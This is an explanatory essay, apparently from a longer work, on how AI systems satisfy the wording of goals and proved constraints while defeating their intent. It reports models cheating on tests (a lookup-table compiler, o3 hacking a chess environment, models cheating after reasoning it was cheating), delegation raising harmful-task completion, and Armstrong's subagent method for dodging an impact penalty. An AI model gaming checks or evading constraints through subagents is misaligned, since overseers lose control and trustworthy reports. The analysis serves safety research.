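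Goodhart's law is about measures. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. The weir is a clear example, because the level at G was a good sign of the town's supply until a successor had a reason to separate the two. The law doesn't cover the list of banned drugs, since nobody used it to measure anything. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind the law. "Extremal Goodhart", in which optimisation pushes a system outside the range where the measure and the goal go together, comes closest to edge instantiation. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone illustrates a milder mechanism, because height correlates imperfectly with what the coach wants.

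Optimising a measure can still serve the goal. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* includes an example from Scott Garrabrant in which a measure and a goal are positively correlated and follow a joint normal distribution, so picking the highest value of the measure is still the best way to get a high value of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites formal results in which the outcome depends on how common extreme values of the goal are relative to extreme gaps between goal and measure. The reservoir is a bad case because the gap can be as wide as possible, with a perfect level at the gauge and no water in the town. The successor is also looking for the cheapest way to keep the level at 2 metres, not for the highest level, and the expensive part is the flowing water that the town needs.

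*Perverse instantiation*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), is the broadest of these terms. *Superintelligence 12*, a post from an online reading group, explains it as an AI doing what people ask when the easiest way to do it turns out to be unforeseen and destructive. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) quotes Bostrom's example of an AI that has the goal "Make us smile" and paralyses people's facial muscles into constant beaming smiles. In John Danaher's summary of Bostrom's book for the technology-ethics institute IEET, the programmers rule out direct interference with facial muscles, and the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them instead, which is a nearest unblocked strategy.

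Arbital treats edge instantiation as a special case of perverse instantiation, and places *unforeseen maximum* between them. An unforeseen maximum occurs when the plan that scores best on a goal is one that the goal's author didn't think of. In 2009 Schmidhuber, the designer of the Gödel machine, proposed that an AI should maximise its progress in compressing its sensory data, and expected this to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would instead build devices that encrypt regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. The data would look random until the key arrived, and then compress enormously.

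Bostrom's examples are about goals, whereas a letter-compliant violation exploits a constraint, but his answer to one common objection applies to both. A very intelligent AI may understand what its designers meant, but its goal is the one they wrote down. The successor at the dam may also know that the engineers wanted the town to have water, but that doesn't affect its choice, because its goal is revenue and its constraint is about the gauge.

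### Christiano's reply and Yudkowsky's answer

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented on Arbital's entry that the argument seemed basically sensible, but mainly as a case against particular designs, such as an AI that pursues an explicit, directly defined goal. Christiano thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build a system to maximise something while ruling out some bad solutions with an improvised penalty, because that approach "looks totally doomed" for many other reasons. In Christiano's view, people who want something they can't define explicitly will have to build a system that doesn't maximise anything explicitly defined. Christiano expected reasonable researchers to work on such designs, and suspected that some who dismiss the problem mean only that they wouldn't build the kind of AI that has it.

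Yudkowsky suggested that the real disagreement with Christiano might be over whether the advanced systems that matter will choose actions for their consequences, or "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". Yudkowsky thought they would. On Yudkowsky's reading, Christiano thought they wouldn't, because "approval agents", which choose actions according to how highly an overseer would rate them, don't work like that. Yudkowsky bet that approval agents would turn out to maximise something at some point, once someone had worked out the architecture in more detail. The bet is worth taking seriously because, as the entry on edge instantiation explains, extreme plans can come from a single stage of a system's reasoning that ranks options and prefers the top one, even if the system as a whole accepts anything good enough.

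Christiano's reply does little to reassure the power company, because the company's successor is the kind of system he calls doomed. It maximises revenue while avoiding certain bad solutions. The proof ensures that it avoids the listed solutions, but doesn't make the list more complete. The reply does, however, contain useful advice about the goal. φ has to rule out so many plans only because the successor earns more whenever the town gets less water. If the goal gave enough weight to the town's supply, honest release would score higher than the weir or the loop, and the engineers would need φ only as a safeguard against mistakes in the goal.

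## Whether a more capable successor finds more loopholes

The reservoir example took it for granted that the successor would think of the weir. A modest planner that only compares gate schedules never would, and it might release water honestly for decades under the same faulty φ. The argument from capability holds that such luck runs out as successors improve. It has four premises:

1. φ permits some plans that defeat the intent, so the specification gap is not empty.
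2. Some of those plans score higher than any honest plan.
3. A more capable successor considers more plans.
4. The successor chooses among permitted plans by their score, not by what the authors of φ intended.

If all four are true, a successor that considers enough plans will choose one that obeys the constraint's wording but violates its intent. Once it has thought of the weir, further search won't make it switch to an honest plan, because no honest plan scores as high. More search can help when the harmful plan scores lower than the best honest one. For example, a planner that knows of an honest plan worth 60 and a harmful one worth 65 will pick the harmful one, but it will switch if it then discovers how to make honest release score 70.

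### The chance of finding a loophole

Call a plan a profitable loophole if φ permits it, it harms the town and it earns more than 70, the most that any honest plan earns. Suppose that a share ε (epsilon) of all the plans the successor might consider are profitable loopholes, and that it considers *N* plans drawn at random. Each draw misses with probability 1 − ε, so *N* independent draws all miss with probability (1 − ε)^*N*. The chance of finding at least one loophole is therefore

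1 − (1 − ε)^*N*.

| Plans considered | Chance if ε is one in a million | Chance if ε is one in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 10% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 63% |

When ε is small, the chance of finding a loophole depends almost entirely on the product of ε and *N*. The right-hand column shows what happens if the engineers patch φ and remove nine-tenths of the loopholes. The patch helps a great deal at first, but a successor that considers ten times as many plans is as likely to find a loophole as the old system was before the patch. Only an ε of exactly zero protects the town no matter how large *N* becomes, and the certificate achieves that only for plans that lower the river at the gauge.

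The model is useful for seeing how quickly a rare loophole can become a likely find, but its numbers shouldn't be taken literally because real searches don't draw plans at random. A planner that keeps improving on its best plan so far mostly tries high-earning plans, where profitable loopholes are much more common than they are overall, so it may find the weir in far fewer than a million steps. Repetition makes a find less likely. If the successor's plans come in batches of 100 near-copies, a million of them amount to only 10,000 independent draws, and the chance of finding the weir falls from 63% to 1%.

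Draws can also depend on earlier results. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models played a series of text games that contained deliberate opportunities to cheat. The models that cheated often needed several games to discover how, but once a model had cheated, it was almost certain to cheat again. The formula gives the chance that a successor discovers a loophole for the first time, after which it can use the loophole again without having to rediscover it.

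The most doubtful assumption is that ε stays fixed while *N* grows. New abilities can create new loopholes. For example, the weir became an option only once the successor could hire contractors. But a successor that understands the engineers better might also consider a smaller share of plans they would hate. If it considers a hundred times as many plans and the share of loopholes among them falls to a hundredth, its chance of finding one hardly changes.

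### Whether loopholes pay

Outside domains like sorting, a formal specification usually permits some behavior its writers didn't intend, but this does no harm if the system has no reason to choose that behavior. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether agents exploit such gaps, using nine faulty reward functions in four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and a video game. They trained agents of different sizes on the faulty reward and scored them on the true one.

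In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled cars joining a motorway. It was meant to keep commutes short but was rewarded for the average speed of the cars. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, but it left the passengers in the stopped cars stranded. The change came suddenly as the networks grew, so performance at smaller sizes gave little warning of it.

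The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of them. In one of the four cases where it did not fall, a pilot in the video game was rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true aim was a high score. More capable agents survived longer, passed more checkpoints and so scored more. This is evidence that greater capability can make a faulty objective harmful, but also that some faulty objectives stay harmless because the best way to satisfy them happens to serve the true aim.

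How often a model uses a loophole also depends on how much work the honest solution takes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on office-like tasks, such as cleaning data and searching logs, in standard and hard versions that had the same shortcuts. A typical honest solution took 12 tool calls in the standard version and 23 in the hard one, and all 13 models cheated more often in the hard version. OpenAI's o3 went from cheating in 11.8% of runs to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from none to 1.8%, an increase too small to be statistically significant on its own, but the pattern across the models is significant. The turbine applies the same principle in reverse, making the loophole less attractive by making honest release worth 96.

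### More search and a bigger model

The third premise treats capability as the number of plans a system considers, but a system can also become more capable by proposing better plans. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) separated the two in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. One of their methods, best-of-*n*, is close to the probability model above. A language model writes *n* answers to a prompt, a reward model (a second network trained to predict people's preferences) scores them, and the highest-scoring answer is kept. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao et al. used scores from a larger "gold" reward model as the true scores.

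As *n* grew, the true score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted it with the formula

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would ordinarily write. It grows slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of *n*. The constant α reflects the early benefit of selection and β the damage from exploiting the reward model's errors. The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. They chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

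Under the same amount of search, a language model five times as large exploited the errors about as much as the smaller one. It had less to gain from selection, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its true score and the score used for selection was also almost the same. This brief comparison of two sizes can't support a general law. The finding that more search leads to more exploitation has held up better. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later work found the same rise and fall in training methods that use no separate reward model.

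*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) offers a more realistic test. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination, as the written specification required, so a program that met the specification would pass both sets. The difference between the two pass rates measured how far the visible tests overstated the agents' success. Giving the agents more search steps did not reliably close this gap, and in the worst cases it often widened.

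One agent, asked for a C compiler, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its program looked up each test program in the table and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. An outer search program compared the candidates by their scores on the visible tests and kept the table.

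The fourth premise can therefore be true of a whole system even if it is false of the model inside it. Using a model that usually writes honest code does not protect against dishonest code when another process generates many candidates with it and keeps the highest-scoring one, because a single dishonest candidate is enough. For example, a successor that asks a well-behaved model for a million plans and carries out the one with the highest revenue is still choosing by score.

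### Understanding an intent and being moved by it

The best objection to the argument is that a more capable system also understands better what people mean. Pan and colleagues' agents learned only from their simulators, so they could not know what traffic engineers want. A modern language model has read a lot about towns and rivers, and would know without being told that a gauge beside a town is there for the town's benefit. If understanding improves as fast as search does, ε could fall as quickly as *N* rises.

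Zhao and colleagues' comparison of models gives this some support. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones did much better on the hidden tests, which Zhao and colleagues attribute partly to a better grasp of the design the specification called for. Even the strongest did somewhat worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. But the comparison mixes honesty with competence. Deliberate exploits were rare, and most failures came from programs whose parts worked separately but not together. A weak model may do much worse on the hidden tests because it can't build the program, so the difference is little evidence of whether it would use a loophole it recognised.

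Bostrom's answer, that a system can understand an intent without being motivated to follow it, applies here too. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen signs of this in language models. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which models had to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of letters and numbers, within set rules. Every model sometimes attempted to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system outside the task. In some cases a model's written reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took that action.

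Other cases look more like misunderstanding. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Thaman found an explicit justification in 72% of the cheating episodes where the model's reasoning was visible, and the models often presented the shortcut as ordinary efficiency. In one run, o3 had to extract identifiers from a large log. It found a file of precomputed answers that the task had not mentioned and copied them, which took two steps instead of about eight. Better understanding might prevent this kind of cheating.

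Greater capability might also make cheating easier. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured how well models could predict what an automatic grader would accept and where that differed from the real task. In its coding environment, models began to cheat only at a size where they also showed this ability, and safety training could partly keep them from acting on it. A model that knows a test is incomplete can use that knowledge to exploit the test, or it can do the job properly anyway. Its motivation decides which it does, and the power company gave its successor no motive except revenue.

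### Cheating rates in current models

If capability itself produced cheating, stronger models should cheat more, and some comparisons fit this. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat a chess engine far too strong for them. The older o1-preview attempted to hack the game's environment in 36% of its runs, while o3 hacked it in 88% and never won a normal game.

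Broader comparisons don't show that cheating generally rises with capability. In Thaman's standard tasks, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar success rates (87.9% and 88.5%), but o3 cheated in 11.8% of runs and Opus 4.5 in none. Two DeepSeek models built on the same base model differed even more in how often they cheated. The one trained mainly on worked examples cheated in 0.6% of runs, and the one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, cheated in 13.9%. Other parts of their later training also differed, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. AISI also found no clear relation between capability and attempted cheating, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal.

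Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave models 154 hard programming problems and test files they could read and edit. Cheating showed no significant trend over time across all the models, and fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. It was far more common on nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers. OpenAI's Codex agent wrote expected answers directly into its program on four of those nine, compared with 0.7% of the problems with sound tests. Gabor and colleagues caution that cheating may have moved to harder tasks, since models solve more of a fixed set of problems each year.

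The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rest of the range, from 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 to 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Newer models cheated less in at least two families. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, and Claude Opus went from 14.1% in version 5 to 4.1% in version 5.5.

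These rates aren't comparable across benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, advises against pooling them or using them to infer an effect of scale, because the models also differ in training and design. But Gray Swan's results are hard to reconcile with a simple law that smarter models cheat more. Developers can evidently train a very capable model to cheat rarely, so whether the fourth premise holds depends on how people build the successor and doesn't follow from its intelligence.

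### From a low test rate to a certified successor

A low rate on Gray Swan's tests is relevant to the weir because some of the test scenarios have the same structure. In one that Faisal describes, an agent was asked to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, which met the request but defeated its purpose. A company choosing between successors has good reason to prefer one that rarely does such things.

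Even so, a rate of 0.8% is high for a system that acts continually. If runs were independent, the chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs would be 1 − 0.992^100, or about 55%. The true figure could be much lower or higher, because cheating may be concentrated in a few kinds of situation. A model that always cheats in one rare situation and never elsewhere can have a low average, and the company can't tell from that average whether its reservoir is a situation where the model cheats. Ordinary testing can't rule out rare failures either. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than one run in a million, an evaluator would need about three million independent runs without a failure.

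Test conditions also differ from those a certified successor would face. The successor may work on harder problems and search much longer than a test allows, and an outer process may keep only the most profitable plan. Thaman's results on harder tasks and the lookup-table compiler both suggest that cheating would then become more common. Other agents can also have a large effect. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found in experiments with about 20,000 agents that those that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. On a new problem with no examples to copy, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

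Measured rates also leave out cheating that evaluators failed to notice. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds and expects more capable models to find methods that are harder to detect and more damaging. A successor could therefore become more dangerous while its measured rate stayed the same. One that exploits a loophole in 0.8% of its decisions does limited harm if it only schedules gates, but much more if it can also order building works.

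## How a proved constraint can fail through subagents and later successors

A successor that can order construction leaves much of the work to other people and machines. The certificate covers the successor's own actions, but it may not cover what a contractor does with the successor's money or what a program does after the successor has written it. The certificate also assumes a model of the river that a smarter successor will probably replace. The successor may also approve successors of its own. So φ can fail even if the first successor, acting alone and with its original model, would never find a loophole in it.

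### Armstrong's subagent

Suppose the engineers respond to the weir by adding a rule that the successor never builds anything in the river. The successor complies, but it sets up a company with its own budget and control program, and the company builds the weir. The rule doesn't prevent this because it covers only the successor's own acts, whereas a condition on the water level at G applies no matter who changes the level. Many rules that people would want to give an AI, such as a rule against breaking into computers, are also about its own acts.

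Stuart Armstrong worked out how an AI could exploit this to get round an *impact measure*, a formula meant to keep an AI's side effects small without listing them. The measure in question, attainable utility preservation, treats impact as a change in what the AI could achieve. Its designers choose a set of auxiliary goals that the AI isn't actually pursuing. The penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is a sum over these goals *R*:

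penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*(*R*, *s*, *a*) − *Q*(*R*, *s*, ∅)|.

Here *Q*(*R*, *s*, *a*) is the reward the AI can expect on goal *R* if it takes action *a* now and does its best for *R* from then on, and ∅ means doing nothing for one turn. The AI maximises its real reward minus the penalty. Seizing a power station would make the AI better able to achieve almost any goal, so the penalty would be large. A parent could turn the formula into a side constraint by requiring a proof that the penalty never exceeds some limit.

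*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, which Armstrong published in 2020, describes a robot on a grid. It earns its real reward by reaching a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button eight moves away. If each turn of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, the robot's ability to achieve that goal is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. Next to the robot are the parts of a second robot, the *subagent*. The first robot then takes these steps:

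1. It assembles the subagent without legs. Throughout this work it could still walk to the red button in eight moves, so its ability stays at 0.43 and the penalty is zero.
2. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then carry out whatever plan the robot prefers.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the subagent on. The penalty is still zero, because the subagent will be idle for long enough that it couldn't obstruct the robot if the robot set off for the red button now.
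4. From then on, the robot does nothing. The formula compares doing nothing with doing nothing, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the subagent does.

A proof that the penalty never rises above zero would be valid throughout. The formula measures what would happen if the robot went for the red button, and the robot never does. In more complicated worlds, the robot would program the subagent to help or hinder it in that hypothetical case just enough to keep the robot's ability constant.

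Some versions of the measure compare the present with a world in which the robot had done nothing since the start. This restricts the subagent somewhat, since it can't press the red button itself, for example, but it is still useful. In one layout, a robot that has to stay at least eight squares from the red button needs 28 moves to reach the blue one. A subagent can go straight there in nine, because the penalty depends on where the first robot is. This works only if the robot gives up control of the subagent. If the subagent would obey an order to press the red button, the robot's ability to get the button pressed would rise as the subagent approached it, and so would the penalty. Armstrong also found that a penalty for losing abilities works better. A robot that gives the subagent its only pair of legs can no longer reach the red button, and is penalized for that.

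One of the researchers who developed attainable utility preservation redesigned the penalty in response. The new version uses the AI's real goal as the only auxiliary goal and penalizes only increases in the AI's ability to achieve it. An AI could still build a subagent to keep that ability low, but it would then be no better at achieving what it wants, so it seems to have no reason to. Armstrong replied that the robot could program the subagent to hold the robot back for one turn if the subagent is finished on schedule, and to start on the real goal at once if it is finished a turn late. Working and pausing then have the same expected value, so the work carries no penalty. The researcher broadly accepted that an AI can undermine the measure by restricting its own future actions, but expected this design flaw to be fixable, as earlier ones had been.

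Armstrong's examples are toy worlds, and their most doubtful assumption is that a real AI could build a capable subagent without incurring the penalty on the way. But they show that proving a limit on the formula does not guarantee a limit on what happens in the world.

### Forbidding everything the successor causes

Extending φ to anything the successor causes would forbid far too much if that included every event that would not have happened without the successor. Cheap electricity might lead a brewery to open upstream and draw water from the river. If the brewery left the town short of water, the successor would have violated φ by selling electricity. The engineers can't prove that nothing the successor does will start such a chain of events, and leaving it switched off has consequences too. A gate that required this proof would therefore reject every successor.

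Narrower definitions would permit the weir again. If φ covers only the effects the successor intends, it exempts a company that the successor set up for revenue and that dries out the river as a by-product. If φ covers what the successor's agents do, someone has to define "agent". Armstrong points out that the robot's helper could be a boulder that it sets rolling past the red button. The boulder can't turn towards the button because of its momentum, and the subagent can't because of its programming, so it's hard to find a principled reason for a formula to treat them differently. People have similar trouble assigning responsibility. One reader asked who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, and observed that the answer depends on his age and many other things.

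The engineers could avoid the question by writing φ about the outcome, such as a minimum flow past the town. This covers the successor, its companies and its boulders equally, but it also makes the successor responsible for farmers who pump water without asking. The engineers can prove such a φ if they assume in *M* that nobody else takes more than a certain amount, but the successor's own company might then make that assumption false. Otherwise they have to give the successor the power to stop people pumping, which is a lot of power to grant for a guarantee about a river.

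A more practical compromise is to require a certificate for every program the successor writes or puts in charge of anything, much as the rule in the chocolate problem applies to successors of successors. This would cover the company's control program but not a human contractor.

### Delegation among language models

Current language models have a related weakness, although nobody has proved that any of them satisfies a constraint. Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, gave six models 49 harmful tasks, and tested each model both alone and with the option to delegate to a second copy of itself. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully carried out 30.6% of the tasks alone and 77.6% with delegation. GPT-5 went from 22.5% to 36.7%, even though its delegating copy passed on the harmful intent in only 2% of the tasks and removed or rewrote it in 69%. A check on whether the delegating copy passed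 on harmful intent would therefore have missed most of the harm.

Delegation doesn't always make things worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell from 20.4% to 4.1%, mainly because its delegating copy refused most of the tasks. Delegation also may not explain the whole increase in the other models, because Ying and colleagues pressured the delegating copy to finish but didn't pressure the model that worked alone.

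Instructions can also weaken as agents pass them on. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this constraint drift. In one of their examples, an agent summarises a rule against deleting files outside a particular folder as "clean up irrelevant files". Each agent may appear to comply even though the original rule no longer governs what happens. A formal φ has an advantage here because a machine can pass it on unchanged. Li and colleagues similarly propose a system that checks every critical action against a signed copy of the rules. But someone still has to write a rule that correctly identifies which effects to forbid.

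### When the successor replaces the model

φ can change meaning even when it is copied exactly. Terms such as "level" and "flow" refer to quantities in the parent's model of the world, and a more capable successor will want a better model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) describes this problem for goals. An *ontology* is an agent's model of what exists, and an *ontological crisis* occurs when the agent adopts a new ontology in which its goal may not be well defined. For example, an agent that knows classical physics might aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. In quantum physics, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the agent's new model may not refer to them at all. The agent can't pursue its goal until the goal is translated into the new model's terms.

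De Blanc proposed a way to find one automatically when both models have a finite number of states. The method searches for two maps, one from new states to old and one back, that let each model stand in for the other with the smallest total error. To measure the error, it translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, translates that result back, and compares it with the new model's own prediction. It repeats the test in the other direction and also compares what the agent would observe. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by probability.

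In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best maps from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. The new middle square corresponded to the old second with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The agent's translated goal was to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

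A side constraint is harder to translate than a goal. Suppose the agent was forbidden to enter the old third square, and the new middle square corresponds to it with a probability of about a half. A goal can give the middle square half the value of the old one, but a constraint must either forbid the square or permit it, and the old proof doesn't settle which. A cautious parent could forbid every new state that might correspond to a forbidden one, but in a detailed model this could rule out almost everything. De Blanc also acknowledged that the method is ad hoc, works only for one class of models and takes too much computation for large ones.

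The same thing can happen at the reservoir. Suppose φ now requires a minimum flow past the town, and the engineers' model represents that flow as a single quantity. The successor's better model separates the water in the channel from the water that seeps through the gravel beneath it. The engineers never had to decide whether seepage counts toward the minimum. Counting it lets the successor release that much less water from the dam, so a successor that picks whichever translation earns more revenue will count it, even though the town draws its water from the channel. This case is also hard to classify as a specification gap or a model gap, because nobody can tell whether φ held in the world until someone decides what "flow" means.

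The engineers could define φ in terms of the successor's sensor readings, since those stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory for goals because a reading is only a proxy for what people care about, and the agent may manipulate it, for instance by jamming a gauge.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses diamonds to separate two difficulties. First, people may not know what diamond consists of. They can define a carbon atom by its six protons and a proton by its quarks, but quarks may consist of something unknown. Second, even if people know exactly what diamond is, they may be unable to find it in the AI's model of the world. This is a serious obstacle with neural networks, whose internal quantities are unlabeled.

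Some concepts are much safer to use in φ than others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when a concept in one model must be recoverable from another. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about certain observations but explain them with different hidden quantities. One agent can be sure that its quantity is a function of the other's, whatever the other's is, exactly when two conditions hold. The observations must be independent of one another once its quantity is known, and each observation alone must determine that quantity. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. Every large part of the gas has the same temperature, and once it is known, the details of one part reveal nothing about the details of another. De Blanc's agent might therefore carry its goal into quantum physics if it defined temperature by this role, without reference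 to atoms.

The theorem helps less with a river, because such concepts don't always exist and the successor's own actions can break the conditions. In an open river, gauges at several points all indicate roughly how much water the river is carrying, so that quantity comes close to meeting both conditions. Once the successor builds a weir, a gauge above it reveals almost nothing about the water below.

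### Chains of accepted updates

If a successor can approve further successors, the parent's decision becomes the first in a series. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proved that, for certain kinds of self-modification that can destroy a safety property, no algorithm can always decide whether the property will survive the next step. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program computes. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

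That conclusion is too strong for a parent that requires proofs, because it needs a proof only about the program it approves and can reject the rest. Gumbau Mezquita also identifies a more practical danger, which is that a new version may start work before its certification is complete and so act for a while without a certificate.

Accepting only genuine improvements is harder than preserving a fixed property. Moser and colleagues proved that no automatic gate can accept exactly the genuine improvements, and showed that several workarounds also fail. A gate that only has to pick one improvement whenever the proposals contain one still fails on a program that works well only if the gate does not pick it. Letting the gate decide partly at random doesn't help if it must still be right at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate. Keeping the gate's code secret makes a candidate that defeats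 it harder to construct, but such a candidate still exists. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person.

Guarantees return if the gate uses a more modest standard. It can count how many of a fixed set of tasks a program completes within a time limit, and try a limited number of candidates. It will then find a candidate with a higher score whenever there is one among them, and never accept one without. But a series of such updates can still make the system worse. Moser and colleagues proved this with a construction that looks like this for six tasks:

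| Version | Correct within the limit | Correct, but too slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Second update | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third update | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The bounded score counts the tasks completed within the limit, and the true score counts all tasks that are eventually completed. Each update speeds up one slow task and ruins another. The faster task raises the bounded score, and the ruined task doesn't lower it because it was already too slow to count. So the gate accepts all three updates, and the true score halves. With 2*k* tasks, the bounded score rises from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*.

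This can happen without deception and without any program reasoning about the gate. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss after the first update, so Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if whatever proposes the updates adapts to the schedule of those longer tests.

A fixed side constraint doesn't drift like this, because φ sets the same standard for every version, whereas a score measures each version against the one before. If the original satisfies φ and the parent accepts each update only with a proof that the new version satisfies φ, the hundredth version satisfies it as fully as the original did. This is a strong reason to prefer a proved constraint to a rising score when a system will change many times.

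The engineers would lose this advantage if they wrote φ relative to the previous version. Suppose φ lets each successor release up to 10% less water than its predecessor. Ten compliant updates could then cut the flow to 0.9^10, or 35% of the original, and twenty to 12%. Even a fixed φ leaves any quantity it omits unprotected. If the gate requires only higher revenue and a level of 2 metres at G, each version can let a little less water past the town than the last and still have a valid certificate.

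### Inheriting the errors in φ

A chain of successors that preserves φ perfectly also preserves any mistakes in φ. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives every outcome the maximum score. An agent that judged this change by its present goal would not use the bug, but for the same reason it would refuse to correct a badly written goal.

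A gate that requires a proof of φ can allow corrections that add a condition, but it blocks any that relax φ. A successor that provably maintains both the level at G and the flow past the town also maintains the level, so it can pass. But a successor that pursues only revenue has no reason to propose a condition that costs money. Now suppose the town needs the river at G lowered for a month so that it can repair its water intake. Unless the scheme gives people a way to revise φ, no certified successor may lower the river, even one that understands why the engineers wanted 2 metres.

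In the mathematical models of *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), catastrophic outcomes remain possible even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees of alignment, if the values behind those guarantees are slightly wrong. The models don't show how likely such outcomes are, because that depends on which wrong values an AI would tend to acquire.

Even if every successor passes on φ unchanged, an error may also do no harm for several generations, until a descendant searches widely enough to find the loophole.

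## What happens when AI searches against formal statements

AI systems already search for proofs of open problems in mathematics and for programs that a verifier will accept. In both areas, people have compared the results with what the formal statements were intended to mean. These comparisons are the nearest thing to field evidence about a successor under a safety constraint, although none of the systems was one.

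### Correct answers to unintended questions

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on the language model Gemini, on the 700 problems that the site then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia's own verifier, which checks arguments written in ordinary mathematical prose, accepted 212 answers. Mathematicians graded only 200 of these because the other 12 were too ambiguous.

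| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 63 correct answers, 50 (79%) solved a problem that Erdős hadn't meant to pose, often a trivial one. Eight of the other 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. The experts took longer to settle whether an answer addressed the intended problem, and whether anyone had already published it, than to check that it was correct.

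The 79% is a poor guide to how often a careful formal statement misses its intent. These problems were stated and checked in ordinary language, and most of the mismatches arose because nobody had told Aletheia the conventions on Bloom's site. "Convolution", for example, can refer to either of two operations in number theory, and Aletheia often chose the one the site doesn't use. A longer prompt might have prevented many of the 50 mismatches.

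It would not have helped with problem 75. The site had copied the wording accurately from one of Erdős's papers, and Aletheia solved the problem as stated, which took real work. Outside experts then explained that Erdős had misstated the question in that paper, so the solution was correct but did not answer the question he had intended.

Feng and colleagues conclude that formal verification can't help with difficulties like these. They are right about the proof, since a Lean proof of problem 75 as printed would have missed the problem's intent just as badly. But writing a problem in Lean forces somebody to choose between the two convolutions, because in Lean they are different functions. The solver can then no longer misread the problem, though whoever writes the statement still can.

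### How formal statements go wrong

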